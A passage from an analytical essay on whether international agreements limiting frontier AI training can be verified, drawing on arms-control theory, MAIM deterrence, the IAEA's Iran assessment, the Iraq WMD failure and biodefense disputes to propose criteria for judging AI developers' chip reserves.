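Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the *dead zone*. States there need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections would reveal too much. The only agreement in that cell, on biological weapons, has no verification system.

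Long-range rockets show that the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could see the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and facilities as the missile force. Washington therefore asked to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Other scholars credit better satellites for the change, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence attributed the improvement to differences in the rockets themselves.

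By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, all of which failed. The Soviet side repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to offer any way of checking. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures an inspection would require could "create an unacceptable risk".

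Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one and neutral results in five. The count is less decisive than it looks because the same two researchers classified the technologies and judged the outcomes, and only five episodes are in the dead zone. For motor vehicles, they list the absence of an agreement but no failed talks, so perhaps nobody wanted one. The data set also leaves out means of production and components (their example is a microprocessor), so it contains neither AI nor the chips that AI runs on.

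### Where large training clusters fit

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in code, so inspectors would need access to the inner workings. AI is also likely to spread through the armed forces and the economy, and states will fear that even limited disclosure would expose other weapons or products. *Dual Use Deception* (2024), CISAC's notice for a talk the two gave at Stanford University, includes AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, in the dead zone.

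They suggest that governments could regulate behaviour rather than capabilities in such cases. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. For a secretly trained model, this would mean waiting until its owner had used it against someone.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful about one part of AI, the large clusters of chips on which developers train frontier models. He places them between missiles in silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a training cluster is hard to hide, because it is a large installation with thousands of chips, draws a great deal of power and depends on a supply chain with few producers. Its use is much harder to see, and here Daley compares it to biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. One cluster can likewise serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence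 analysis and military programmes.

Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Daley partly because they have different rules in mind. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector could separate military AI from civilian AI. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The purpose of the run wouldn't matter, so inspectors would only have to measure its size. This seems a good reason to treat training clusters as at least partly outside the dead zone.

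Until training starts, a cluster built as a reserve for contingencies looks the same from outside as one built for a secret run, so an observer can learn only what the owner could do with it. The size of a training run is also not a permanent measure of danger, as Daley accepts. Training methods keep improving, and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

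Katzke and Futerman go further than Daley. They agree that arms control for AI generally is unlikely to succeed, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be both distinguishable, because it would need the very largest data centres, and poorly integrated, because no economy could depend on a system that did not yet exist. The argument about size was reasonable for the methods of late 2024, though they note that it would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far less computation. The argument about integration is less convincing, because the clusters that would train such a system may serve ordinary paying customers in the meantime.

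One useful suggestion is for states to keep the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspecting one would reveal little about the other. The history of rockets supports this, since missiles became easier to identify partly because of where the superpowers chose to put them. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its reserve is for emergencies could similarly house it apart from its research machines.

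### The trade-off between transparency and security

Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests needed inspectors, but every visit would also have been a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley uses the episode to show that both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist.

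*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) gives a general theory of this difficulty. As Katzke and Futerman summarise it, an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being inspected. In many cases no level of monitoring does both, so states accept an arms race.

Satellites and automated sensors can check a site without anyone going inside, but Daley argues that better technology can also make agreement harder. A rival who analyzes data to detect a forbidden training run can learn other things from it. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is in a crisis. A rival can also store the data and analyze it later with stronger tools, so the country handing it over has to consider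 what future systems might extract.

Daley describes a cycle that follows from this:

1. A state fears what a rival could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying.
3. The rival improves its analysis to make up for the missing data. It becomes better at detecting violations and also better at inferring everything else.
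4. The state now assumes the worst about any data it releases, while the rival asks for more access to settle its doubts.
5. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's own politics point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
6. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which brings back the original fear of spying in a stronger form.

Politics has the most influence on the fifth step. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed how well this might work and treated any chance of it as reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country caught trying. Neither side could determine from the physics alone how much risk was acceptable. Daley expects similar disputes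 over how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to catch, and how quickly.

There is no AI treaty under which anyone could have observed the whole cycle, but its parts are familiar from other fields. For example, in its report on anti-satellite weapons, the Reagan administration complained about both undetectable cheating and dangerous inspections.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes that monitoring should have *filterability*: inspectors can get the answer to the compliance question without learning everything else, and the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Suppose inspectors need to know whether any run at a data centre exceeded a limit in March. A complete record of the centre's activity would show this but also expose the developer's working methods. A filtered system would report only whether a run exceeded the limit.

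Even such a short answer can reveal the laboratory's schedule if inspectors ask for it every day, because they would see the dates on which it changes. Daley therefore wants tests of what leaks when someone repeats a question or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have so far measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks, and he calls it conjecture that filtering could work against a hostile state. Filtering also cannot limit what intelligence services learn by their own means.

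The opponents in the fifth step may demand much better monitoring than is needed. Katzke and Futerman model the race to superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other is racing. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even rough monitoring could be enough.

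This result depends heavily on valuing a lone win at 2. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other was holding back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice at any level of confidence, and verification would not help. Katzke and Futerman defend the low value by arguing that a lone winner would still risk a war, the loss of control over its own AI and the collapse of its political system. A government that thinks those risks are small would choose a higher value. Daley's proposal has the same limit, because he assumes that neither side expects a brief lead to become a lasting monopoly.

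### The costs of the two errors

An official judging a suspicious cluster can miss a covert project or raise a false alarm. Missing a project could lead to strategic surprise, in which a rival suddenly has a model that nobody had prepared for. Late detection may be little better than none. Daley says that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but not a warning.

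A false alarm also does harm. Sanctions on a developer that was only preparing defensively would hurt its customers and suppliers. In Jervis's terms, they would also deepen the security dilemma, because the developer would have better evidence that the other side is hostile and that it had been right to prepare. Other developers would notice and might hide their own reserves.

Suppose an official must decide whether to act against a project that may be covert. Let *M* be the harm from missing a covert project, *F* the harm from acting against a harmless one, and *q* the probability that the project is covert. If action reliably stops a covert project, it is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the official should act at any probability above 10%. If the response could itself start a war, making the two errors equally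 harmful, the threshold rises to 50%. The official therefore needs little evidence to request information, which has a low *F*, but a great deal to justify sabotage.

The harm from missing a real threat also depends on how well a country could recover. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time it was certain of a threat, so it reacted to weaker signs. A country close behind the leader in AI could likewise tolerate more doubt about a rival's data centres than one that thought it could never catch up.

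*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on the fear of failing to detect a rival's bid for dominance through AI. The system is called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. They could begin by spying, then covertly spoil the training or make chips fail more often, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. Since every state knows this, none should attempt the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

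For a developer with an ambiguous reserve, the main objection to MAIM is that it requires saboteurs to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. This is hard to do, and they have to do it before training finishes, while the evidence is thinnest. A mistake could wreck a harmless business or start a conflict. Katzke and Futerman, writing a few months before Hendrycks and colleagues published the scheme, also expected rivals to consider attacking a superintelligence project. They counted this among the chief dangers of a race, since a state might gamble that a limited strike would not lead to a wider war.

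Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate that states might attack harmless targets. They reply that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so states need not rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that an AI system could one day examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new model. To limit escalation, they want each power to make clear in advance how it would respond.

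The reply is partly right, because an owner who fears sabotage does have a reason to allow inspections. But it holds only if inspections can provide reassurance without exposing secrets, which Daley thinks nobody has yet shown. Inspections would also give a hostile state a better list of targets. Covert sabotage adds another source of confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives attackers cover. For the same reason, a developer whose training run failed because of an ordinary fault might conclude that a rival had attacked it.

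MAIM also makes some protective measures look aggressive. Jervis described the same reversal in nuclear strategy, where a shield over a country's cities counts as offensive because it would let the country attack without fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, and warn that even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. A developer might still want a hardened second site for ordinary reasons, such as protection from fires and power cuts, but a rival that relied on the threat of sabotage could see the site as preparation to survive an attack and finish training.

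## How inspectors have judged intent in nuclear and biological cases

Governments have had to judge the intent behind ambiguous buildings and purchases before. International inspectors reached a conclusion about Iran's nuclear research in 2015, after thirteen years of suspicion. American and British intelligence agencies reached the wrong conclusion about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Nobody had the authority to rule on secret American research into biological defence, and the argument over it never ended.

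### Iran

In 2002 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, began to worry that military organisations in Iran were secretly working on a nuclear warhead. By 2011 it had sorted its evidence into twelve areas, including management, purchasing, explosives, computer modelling and fitting a warhead to a missile. In July 2015 Iran promised answers and also concluded a nuclear deal meant to keep it at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. The IAEA issued its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) that December.

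Member states gave the agency intelligence, including a large collection of documents on warhead work. The agency added commercial satellite images, records of attempted purchases, articles by Iranian scientists, interviews, visits to workshops and environmental samples from one building. In 2011 it judged the material credible overall because independent sources agreed on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. In 2015 it assessed each of the twelve areas separately, then considered the nature, amount and coherence of all the information over time.

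It needed the second step because many of the individual items had another possible explanation.

| Evidence | Other explanation | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting detonators | Growing civilian and conventional military use | Features relevant to a nuclear device |
| A system for setting off explosives at many points at once | A small number of other applications | Features relevant to a nuclear device |
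| Computer modelling | Some of it also applies to conventional explosives | Iran had modelled a nuclear device, but incompletely |
| Uranium that might have gone to the project | Measurement error could account for any such amount | No credible sign of diversion |

The agency checked Iran's explanations against dates and details. Iran said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in May 2014 it listed five accidents in support. The agency found that the list did not fit the period in question and was unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran produced six more accidents in October 2015. Their dates fitted, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also claimed that the oil and gas industry needed such detonators, but the agency accepted that this explanation was consistent with specialised practice.

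Purchasing was harder to interpret. Iran had bought goods for its nuclear fuel work through companies with no direct link to its atomic energy organisation or defence ministry, and this disguised the real user. Iran complained that sanctions made it difficult to buy what its nuclear programme needed. A country might use front companies to get round sanctions on a permitted programme or to supply a forbidden one.

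The agency had the most trouble at Parchin, a military complex where it suspected Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests in 2000. It asked for access in February 2012 and got it in September 2015. In the meantime, satellite pictures appeared to show Iran covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When the agency's director general visited, he saw no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples taken there showed no trace of such storage.

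The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. It did not treat the alterations as proof of nuclear work. The samples contained two particles of what appeared to be processed uranium, which the agency considered too few to show a connection with nuclear material.

The IAEA concluded overall that before the end of 2003 Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device "as a coordinated effort". Some activities continued afterwards without that coordination, but the agency had no credible sign of any after 2009. Iran had not gone beyond conducting feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain relevant skills and capabilities.

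The agency thus distinguished studies from a weapons programme by how far the work had progressed and whether anyone was coordinating it. Iran did some of its modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, and such modelling is hard to explain as civilian research. But the calculations were fragmentary, and the agency saw no organisation at that time linking them to work on explosives or missiles. It did not rule on whether Iran's leaders had ever decided to build a bomb. Skills that remain after a project is cancelled may have been kept deliberately as a hedge or may simply be left over, and the agency did not try to determine which.

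Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objected that for most of the twelve areas the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence. The objection is largely fair, since the agency reported receiving nothing new in three areas, and in a fourth it confirmed only that two workshops existed and matched their description in the documents. The agency's board nevertheless adopted a resolution on the assessment that month, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported.

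In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and said they proved that Iran had planned to build nuclear weapons. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings. But in May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared nuclear material in some of the work. This report is consistent with the dates in the 2015 findings but casts doubt on their reassurance about uranium.

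### Iraq

Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes before sanctions could end, and sent inspectors to check. The inspectors left in December 1998. Duelfer, in *Finding the Truth*, writes that American intelligence agencies had come to depend on the inspectors' data and had not developed their own sources to replace it.

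In October 2002 those agencies quickly drafted an estimate, and the US government prepared for war believing that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons it could use against American troops. A month earlier the British government had claimed in a dossier that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about 1,600 people, searched for weapons, starting from a list of more than 500 suspect sites. The team found some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared, but no stockpiles.

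Charles Duelfer took over the search in January 2004 and shifted its focus to the reasons for Iraq's behaviour. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the resulting Duelfer report (2004), concludes that Iraq had lost essentially all its capability in 1991. After that, Saddam Hussein mainly wanted to end the sanctions, which required convincing the UN that he had disarmed. But he considered Iran his chief enemy and believed that doubt about his weapons made Iran hesitate, so he feared that inspections would expose his weakness. He never resolved the conflict between ending the sanctions and deterring Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether their country had the weapons, according to a report by the broadcaster RFE/RL on Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate.

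Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was poor evidence that it was hiding weapons, because it would also have obstructed them if it had no weapons and wanted Iran to think it did. An intercepted conversation between two generals might not have helped either, because the generals could have mistakenly believed that Iraq had weapons.

In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry, published as the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), examined how analysts had come to be so confident. The committee found no deliberate distortion, RFE/RL reported, but it did find a tendency to over-react to earlier mistakes. A press report archived by Global Policy Forum quotes its warning that such estimates, "shorn of their caveats", could become the "prevailing wisdom". When evidence on chemical and biological programmes was ambiguous, British analysts tended to infer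 that a banned programme existed.

The committee also saw signs that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's central assessments, had based estimates on the worst case without always saying so. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter from Britain's later public inquiry into the war, repeats this criticism. British assessments also relied on old suspicions to keep mentioning one biological agent until March 2003, rating Iraq's possession of it somewhere between "possibly" and "probably". Little new intelligence had arrived in the meantime, and most of that was historical or unconvincing, according to a passage of the review printed in The Independent.

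An assessment of Iraq dated 9 September 2002 was meant partly for military contingency planning, and Butler's committee thought cautious judgements appropriate for that purpose. A commander deciding whether soldiers need protective suits should allow for the worst. Officials then used the same judgements in the public dossier, shortened and without some of their caveats, and readers wrongly took them as a description of what Iraq had.

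The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to restore his weapons once sanctions had ended and the economy had stabilised. It found no written plan for this and no group of planners. His lieutenants inferred the aim from knowing him for a long time and from occasional remarks he made. The Arms Control Association reported that President George W. Bush continued to defend the invasion, citing the report as proof that Saddam had kept the "intent to produce weapons of mass destruction". Even if Bush was right about the intent, the invading governments had claimed that the weapons already existed. A wish to resume a programme after sanctions end is closer to a contingency plan whose trigger was never written down.

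Duelfer argues that analysts should not expect to find documents recording that wish, since Saddam often left sensitive decisions unrecorded, and that a lack of evidence for the wish was not evidence against it. This argument is reasonable for a dictatorship run by word of mouth, but a careless analyst could defend any suspicion in the same way.

The group also compared the accounts of detained officials with one another and with captured documents, allowing for many officials' fear of prosecution. It traced Iraq's oil income and found that Saddam had steered contracts towards people and countries that could help to end the sanctions. This supports the conclusion that ending them took priority. He had also rebuilt his military-industrial organisation as money became available. Duelfer interprets this as a way to preserve the ability to make banned weapons, but a government that feared Iran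 would have wanted the same organisation for conventional arms.

### Biological defence

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the same material can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. The treaty bans making or keeping biological agents unless "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount. It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Outsiders can check part of the justification by comparing the amount a laboratory holds with what its stated work requires. But the treaty sets no numerical limits, and the article containing the ban does not mention research.

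*The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, by the American arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, recounts that a 1969 British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research aimed at producing the weapons. An earlier British paper had proposed opening disputed work to international investigation. American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the final text.

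The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. The presidential directive confined the remaining programme to defence, but allowed research into offensive aspects where necessary to determine what defences were needed. A supporting study distinguished defensive programmes, which would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, from offensive ones, which would concentrate on mass production and on turning agents into weapons.

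In 2001 the American press revealed secret projects that came much closer to the second description. The Pentagon had sponsored a small germ factory in the Nevada desert to find out how easily terrorists or a hostile state could build one. The work also included making and testing model biological bombs. Critics said the treaty banned this. The Clinton and Bush administrations both said it allowed defensive work on agents and delivery systems.

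Both sides can rely on the treaty's wording. It makes an exception for agents held for protective purposes but no such exception for weapons. However, it covers only weapons designed for hostile use, and a government that builds one bomb to study it can deny having that purpose. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, a legal article, describes a wide grey area between permitted and prohibited activity. It treats this type of "threat assessment" as less credibly defensive than equipping hospitals or monitoring outbreaks.

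Secrecy made the American position harder to defend. According to the Acronym Institute, the Pentagon said in 1989 that its biological defence programme developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", and that all the work was unclassified. A foreign official who relied on that statement would have been misled about what the United States was doing, whether or not the statement covered the later projects.

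In a 1970 study, Leitenberg concluded that an expert could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but largely by knowing or suspecting the purpose of the whole national programme. He later called this reasoning circular. If analysts rely on their view of a programme to interpret the research they are judging it by, their conclusion can depend on the country's reputation.

Reputation can mislead in either direction. In 2001 a group called the Sunshine Project accused German army laboratories of offensive work, partly because one of them held a bacterium with added genes for antibiotic resistance. The German scientists had received the strain with the genes already in it from a Swedish defence laboratory, which used them as ordinary markers in experiments. Leitenberg is convincing about the genes, but he also appeals to Sweden's reputation when he remarks that no one would suspect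 the Swedish laboratory of offensive work.

A checklist can reduce the dependence on reputation. In 1993, American military intelligence drew one up that compared weapons facilities with legitimate ones on 40 characteristics, including who paid for the work, whether the budget was too large for the output, whether the site sold any products, and whether the raw materials going in matched what came out. Leitenberg thought the list separated weapons plants from commercial sites reasonably well, but warned against relying on any single item. America's own public health laboratories, for example, hold dangerous foreign microbes under tight security. The list would probably be less useful in the case in dispute, because a military laboratory working purely on defence would also have army funding and guards, and would have no products to sell.

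In 2002 the United States accused Cuba of having at least a "limited offensive" biological research and development effort, but published no evidence. Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open. That October a group organised by a Washington research centre toured nine sites in three days. It saw only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba had listed in its submissions under the treaty, and missed two of the four with high-containment laboratories. The group had never claimed that its tour was an inspection. John Bolton, the American official who made the charge, repeated it in March 2004 but conceded that the intelligence was problematic and that some sources were of doubtful reliability.

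Leitenberg asks how Cuba's alleged experiments differed from those in the American defence programme, which had worked with dozens of dangerous microbes since 1969. He expected Cuba to demand a visit to an American military site in return for any access to its own, a demand Washington would certainly have refused. Chinese officials appeared to believe that the United States had an offensive programme, and during talks on a verification system they wanted it to declare all its biological defence facilities. According to a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, Leitenberg worries that growth in American defensive research could encourage other states to seek biological weapons.

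Accepting every claim of defensive purpose would also be a mistake. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran a large offensive programme. According to an article in Rorotoko, American intelligence had serious trouble assessing the Soviet programme throughout the Cold War and Iraq's before 1991. Roffey, of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, writes that a programme can drift from defensive towards offensive work if oversight and transparency are inadequate. A verdict that was correct when a project started may therefore be wrong a few years later.

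### What carries over to AI developers

The IAEA's method in Iran is the easiest to adapt. An inspector at an AI developer could ask whether separate activities serve one project, without trying to establish what the chief executive privately wants. Spare chips, a new collection of training data and a team of engineers all have ordinary uses, but they would be much harder to explain if a single manager, budget and deadline tied them to an undeclared training run. The inspector could also ask how far the work has got, to distinguish a paper on how to train a larger model after an export ban from a half-trained model.

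Explanations are easy to check. If a developer says it bought extra chips to cover power failures, the inspector can ask for a list of the failures and compare it with the purchase dates. As with Iran's accidents, a poor answer would weaken the explanation without proving that the developer has a secret project.

The Iraq failure suggests that when government officials assume the worst about a foreign laboratory, they should record that assumption and the date of their newest evidence, and keep both attached whenever someone reuses the estimate. A ministry can sensibly plan for the possibility that a foreign company has a secret model without announcing that the company has one. Officials should also expect bluffs. To impress investors, a developer may hint at a model it does not have, then resist an audit that would embarrass it.

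AI developers may also do a form of threat assessment, deliberately giving a model dangerous abilities in order to study defences against them. If officials accept a defensive explanation from a domestic company but reject it from a foreign one doing the same work, they are judging by reputation. They can reduce this problem by writing down their criteria before they look at a case and trying them first on a laboratory they trust.

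Inspectors of AI would lack the physical evidence that the IAEA could use. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a facility's records. At one Iranian laboratory, they found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms in 2011, and in 2014 they concluded that it was within measurement error. Nuclear work can also leave particles in a building, while the owner of a model can copy or delete it without leaving any such residue. Inspectors can count chips, but a forbidden training run does not use them up, and the same chips can serve customers the next day.

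Private companies do most of the work in AI, which changes both the access inspectors can get and the evidence they can find. Duelfer could treat the Iraqi government's intentions as one man's. A company's directors, investors and research teams may want different things, but a company also has more potential witnesses, who can resign and talk more safely than an Iraqi official could. Iran had accepted inspections by treaty, but a foreign developer usually has not, and it may refuse a visit simply to protect trade secrets. The biological checklists would also be much less useful. They list military funding and a lack of commercial products as warning signs, and a developer with millions of paying customers could train a secret model without showing either.

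AI differs from the nuclear and biological cases most in speed. The IAEA waited 43 months to enter the building at Parchin. At Moonshot's usual pace of roughly one major model every six months, a developer could release seven in that time. The Iraq Survey Group needed about sixteen months to reach a verdict, even with Iraq's leaders in custody and its oil records in hand. An AI developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation by then. Inspectors would need access rights agreed before any dispute, and records that developers had kept as they worked.

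## Criteria and evidence for classifying an AI developer's activity

Inspectors need criteria as well as access and good records. The definitions of a contingency plan, a hedge and advance preparation suggest eight things to check about an activity, such as a chip purchase or a training run. The list comes from reasoning about those definitions rather than from trials on real developers, although courts and export officials use similar lists for related problems.

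| Criterion | Evidence that bears on it | Who can obtain it | Competing innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written trigger | Dated plans, board minutes, records of drills | The developer's own government, auditors | A young company plans informally |
| Scale against demonstrated need | Chip orders, electricity use, customer numbers | Suppliers, power companies, partly foreign governments | Fast growth or a bulk discount |
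| Timing against public warnings | Order dates, compared with draft rules and press reports | Suppliers, any government that can question them | The developer reads the news |
| Reversibility | Resale and cancellation terms, whether a trained model exists | Contract partners, auditors | Suppliers refuse flexible terms |
| Who authorised the work | Signatures, budgets, reporting lines | The developer's own government, employees | One executive runs several projects |
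| Who was told | Filings, staff briefings | Regulators, employees | The duty to report is unclear |
| False statements or disguised ownership | Company registers, payments, customs papers | Exporters, banks, intelligence agencies | The developer is hiding from competitors or from unrelated sanctions |
| Whether the activity makes sense if the feared event never comes | What the chips and staff do in the meantime | Inspectors, employees | Ordinary commercial use |

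A foreign government usually cannot demand a developer's records, so it depends heavily on people who are willing to talk. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best at finding covert projects. He suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Paid informants have a reason to exaggerate, so investigators would still have to check their accounts against documents.

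### Plans and the people who approve them

American executives may not trade their own companies' shares on inside information, so many adopt a plan that, much like the written trigger, fixes their sales in advance. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) explains that an executive who follows the procedures in the regulation Rule 10b5-1 has a defence against a charge of insider trading. It examined more than 20,000 such plans and found that some executives had used them for large, opportunistic sales. The warning signs were a short wait between adopting a plan and the first sale, a plan for only one sale, and sales that began just before the company announced its earnings. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 38% of the plans adopted in a given quarter led to trades before that quarter's announcement.

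A developer could write a trigger into its plan a week before acting on it. Investigators should therefore find out when the developer wrote the plan and how soon it acted. They should also ask for abandoned plans, because a company with five contingency plans for the same chips, each with a different trigger, can nearly always claim that one of them applied. In stock trading, *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) found that chief executives appear to benefit from selectively cancelling their prearranged plans to sell shares.

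Larcker and colleagues could not determine for certain whether any of the executives had traded on inside information, as Cooley PubCo (2021) points out. Their evidence of abuse came from averages over thousands of plans. There are far too few frontier AI developers for averages like that, so a suspicious date in one developer's plan will be grounds for suspicion but not proof.

Investigators may learn more from who approved the work than from the wording of the plan. The reserve looks like insurance if the manager responsible for keeping services running holds it and only the board can release it, but it looks like part of the research budget if the head of research can draw on it at will. Staff outside the research team can also know about these arrangements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes finance, procurement and legal staff among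 the employees who could know about a violation.

### Stocks, dates and use

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives chip exporters eleven signs that a buyer may be diverting chips illegally. Two concern scale: the buyer's business does not normally need so many chips, or the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.

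A developer that stores spare chips as a hedge may have no power or cooling for them because it does not plan to switch them on. An investigator who took this as a warning sign would mistake the hedge for covert preparation. A large order is more worrying if the developer can show neither a data centre that could run the chips nor a warehouse where an inspector could count them.

Foreign observers can use electricity consumption as a rough check on the scale of a developer's computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and proposes monitoring power grids and off-grid generation for signs of large data centres. It also warns that a state could generate substantial power covertly, given the size of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Power monitoring also cannot detect chips that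 have not yet been installed.

Dates are harder to interpret. BIS treats it as a warning sign if a buyer first received advanced chips after October 2022, when the controls began, and advises exporters to check whether the buyer was founded after that date. Many honest AI companies would fail both checks only because they are young.

Governments also influence when developers order chips. Zlotnick, who had taken part in CIA research on probability, gives an example of such influence in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against putting Soviet missiles in Cuba, hoping to stop the shipments. An analyst who counted the warnings as evidence of missiles, because a president is more likely to issue them when missiles are on the way, would have overlooked this intended effect. Similarly, an official who threatens a chip ban partly causes the rush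 of orders that follows, so an investigator can learn little from it about any one buyer. A developer that ordered before any public warning may have had private information, or may not have been thinking about restrictions at all.

The developer's behavior while no restriction arrives is usually better evidence. Insurance costs money and pays out only if the feared event happens, so a developer that claims to be insuring itself against a restriction should be able to show the cost, such as warehouse rent or income lost on idle chips. If the chips are training a model the developer would want anyway, insurance does not explain why it has them. The training may still be ordinary business, so the investigator then has to ask whether the developer has hidden it from anyone entitled to know.

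### Silence and deception

Silence is evidence against a developer only if it had a clear duty to report at the time. Refusing to answer is a little more informative than silence. BIS says a customer's unwillingness to confirm certain facts may be a red flag. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

That presumption seems fair for a developer that has agreed to inspections in advance, but much less fair for one that has not. Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons to hide. Baker and colleagues also suggest defining non-cooperation as a procedural violation. This is the better option because a government can then penalise a refusal without claiming to know the reason for it.

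False statements are different because an honest planner has little to gain from them. A developer that tells its regulator that 10,000 chips are in storage, while the chips are running, takes a legal risk that defensive contingency planning does not require. Disguised ownership is also serious but, as with Iran's front companies, it fits more than one kind of wrongdoing. A developer under an export ban could hide its ownership or control behind shell companies just to keep its ordinary customers online. That would be evasion, and possibly a crime, but not preparation for a new capability.

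### Ranking the evidence

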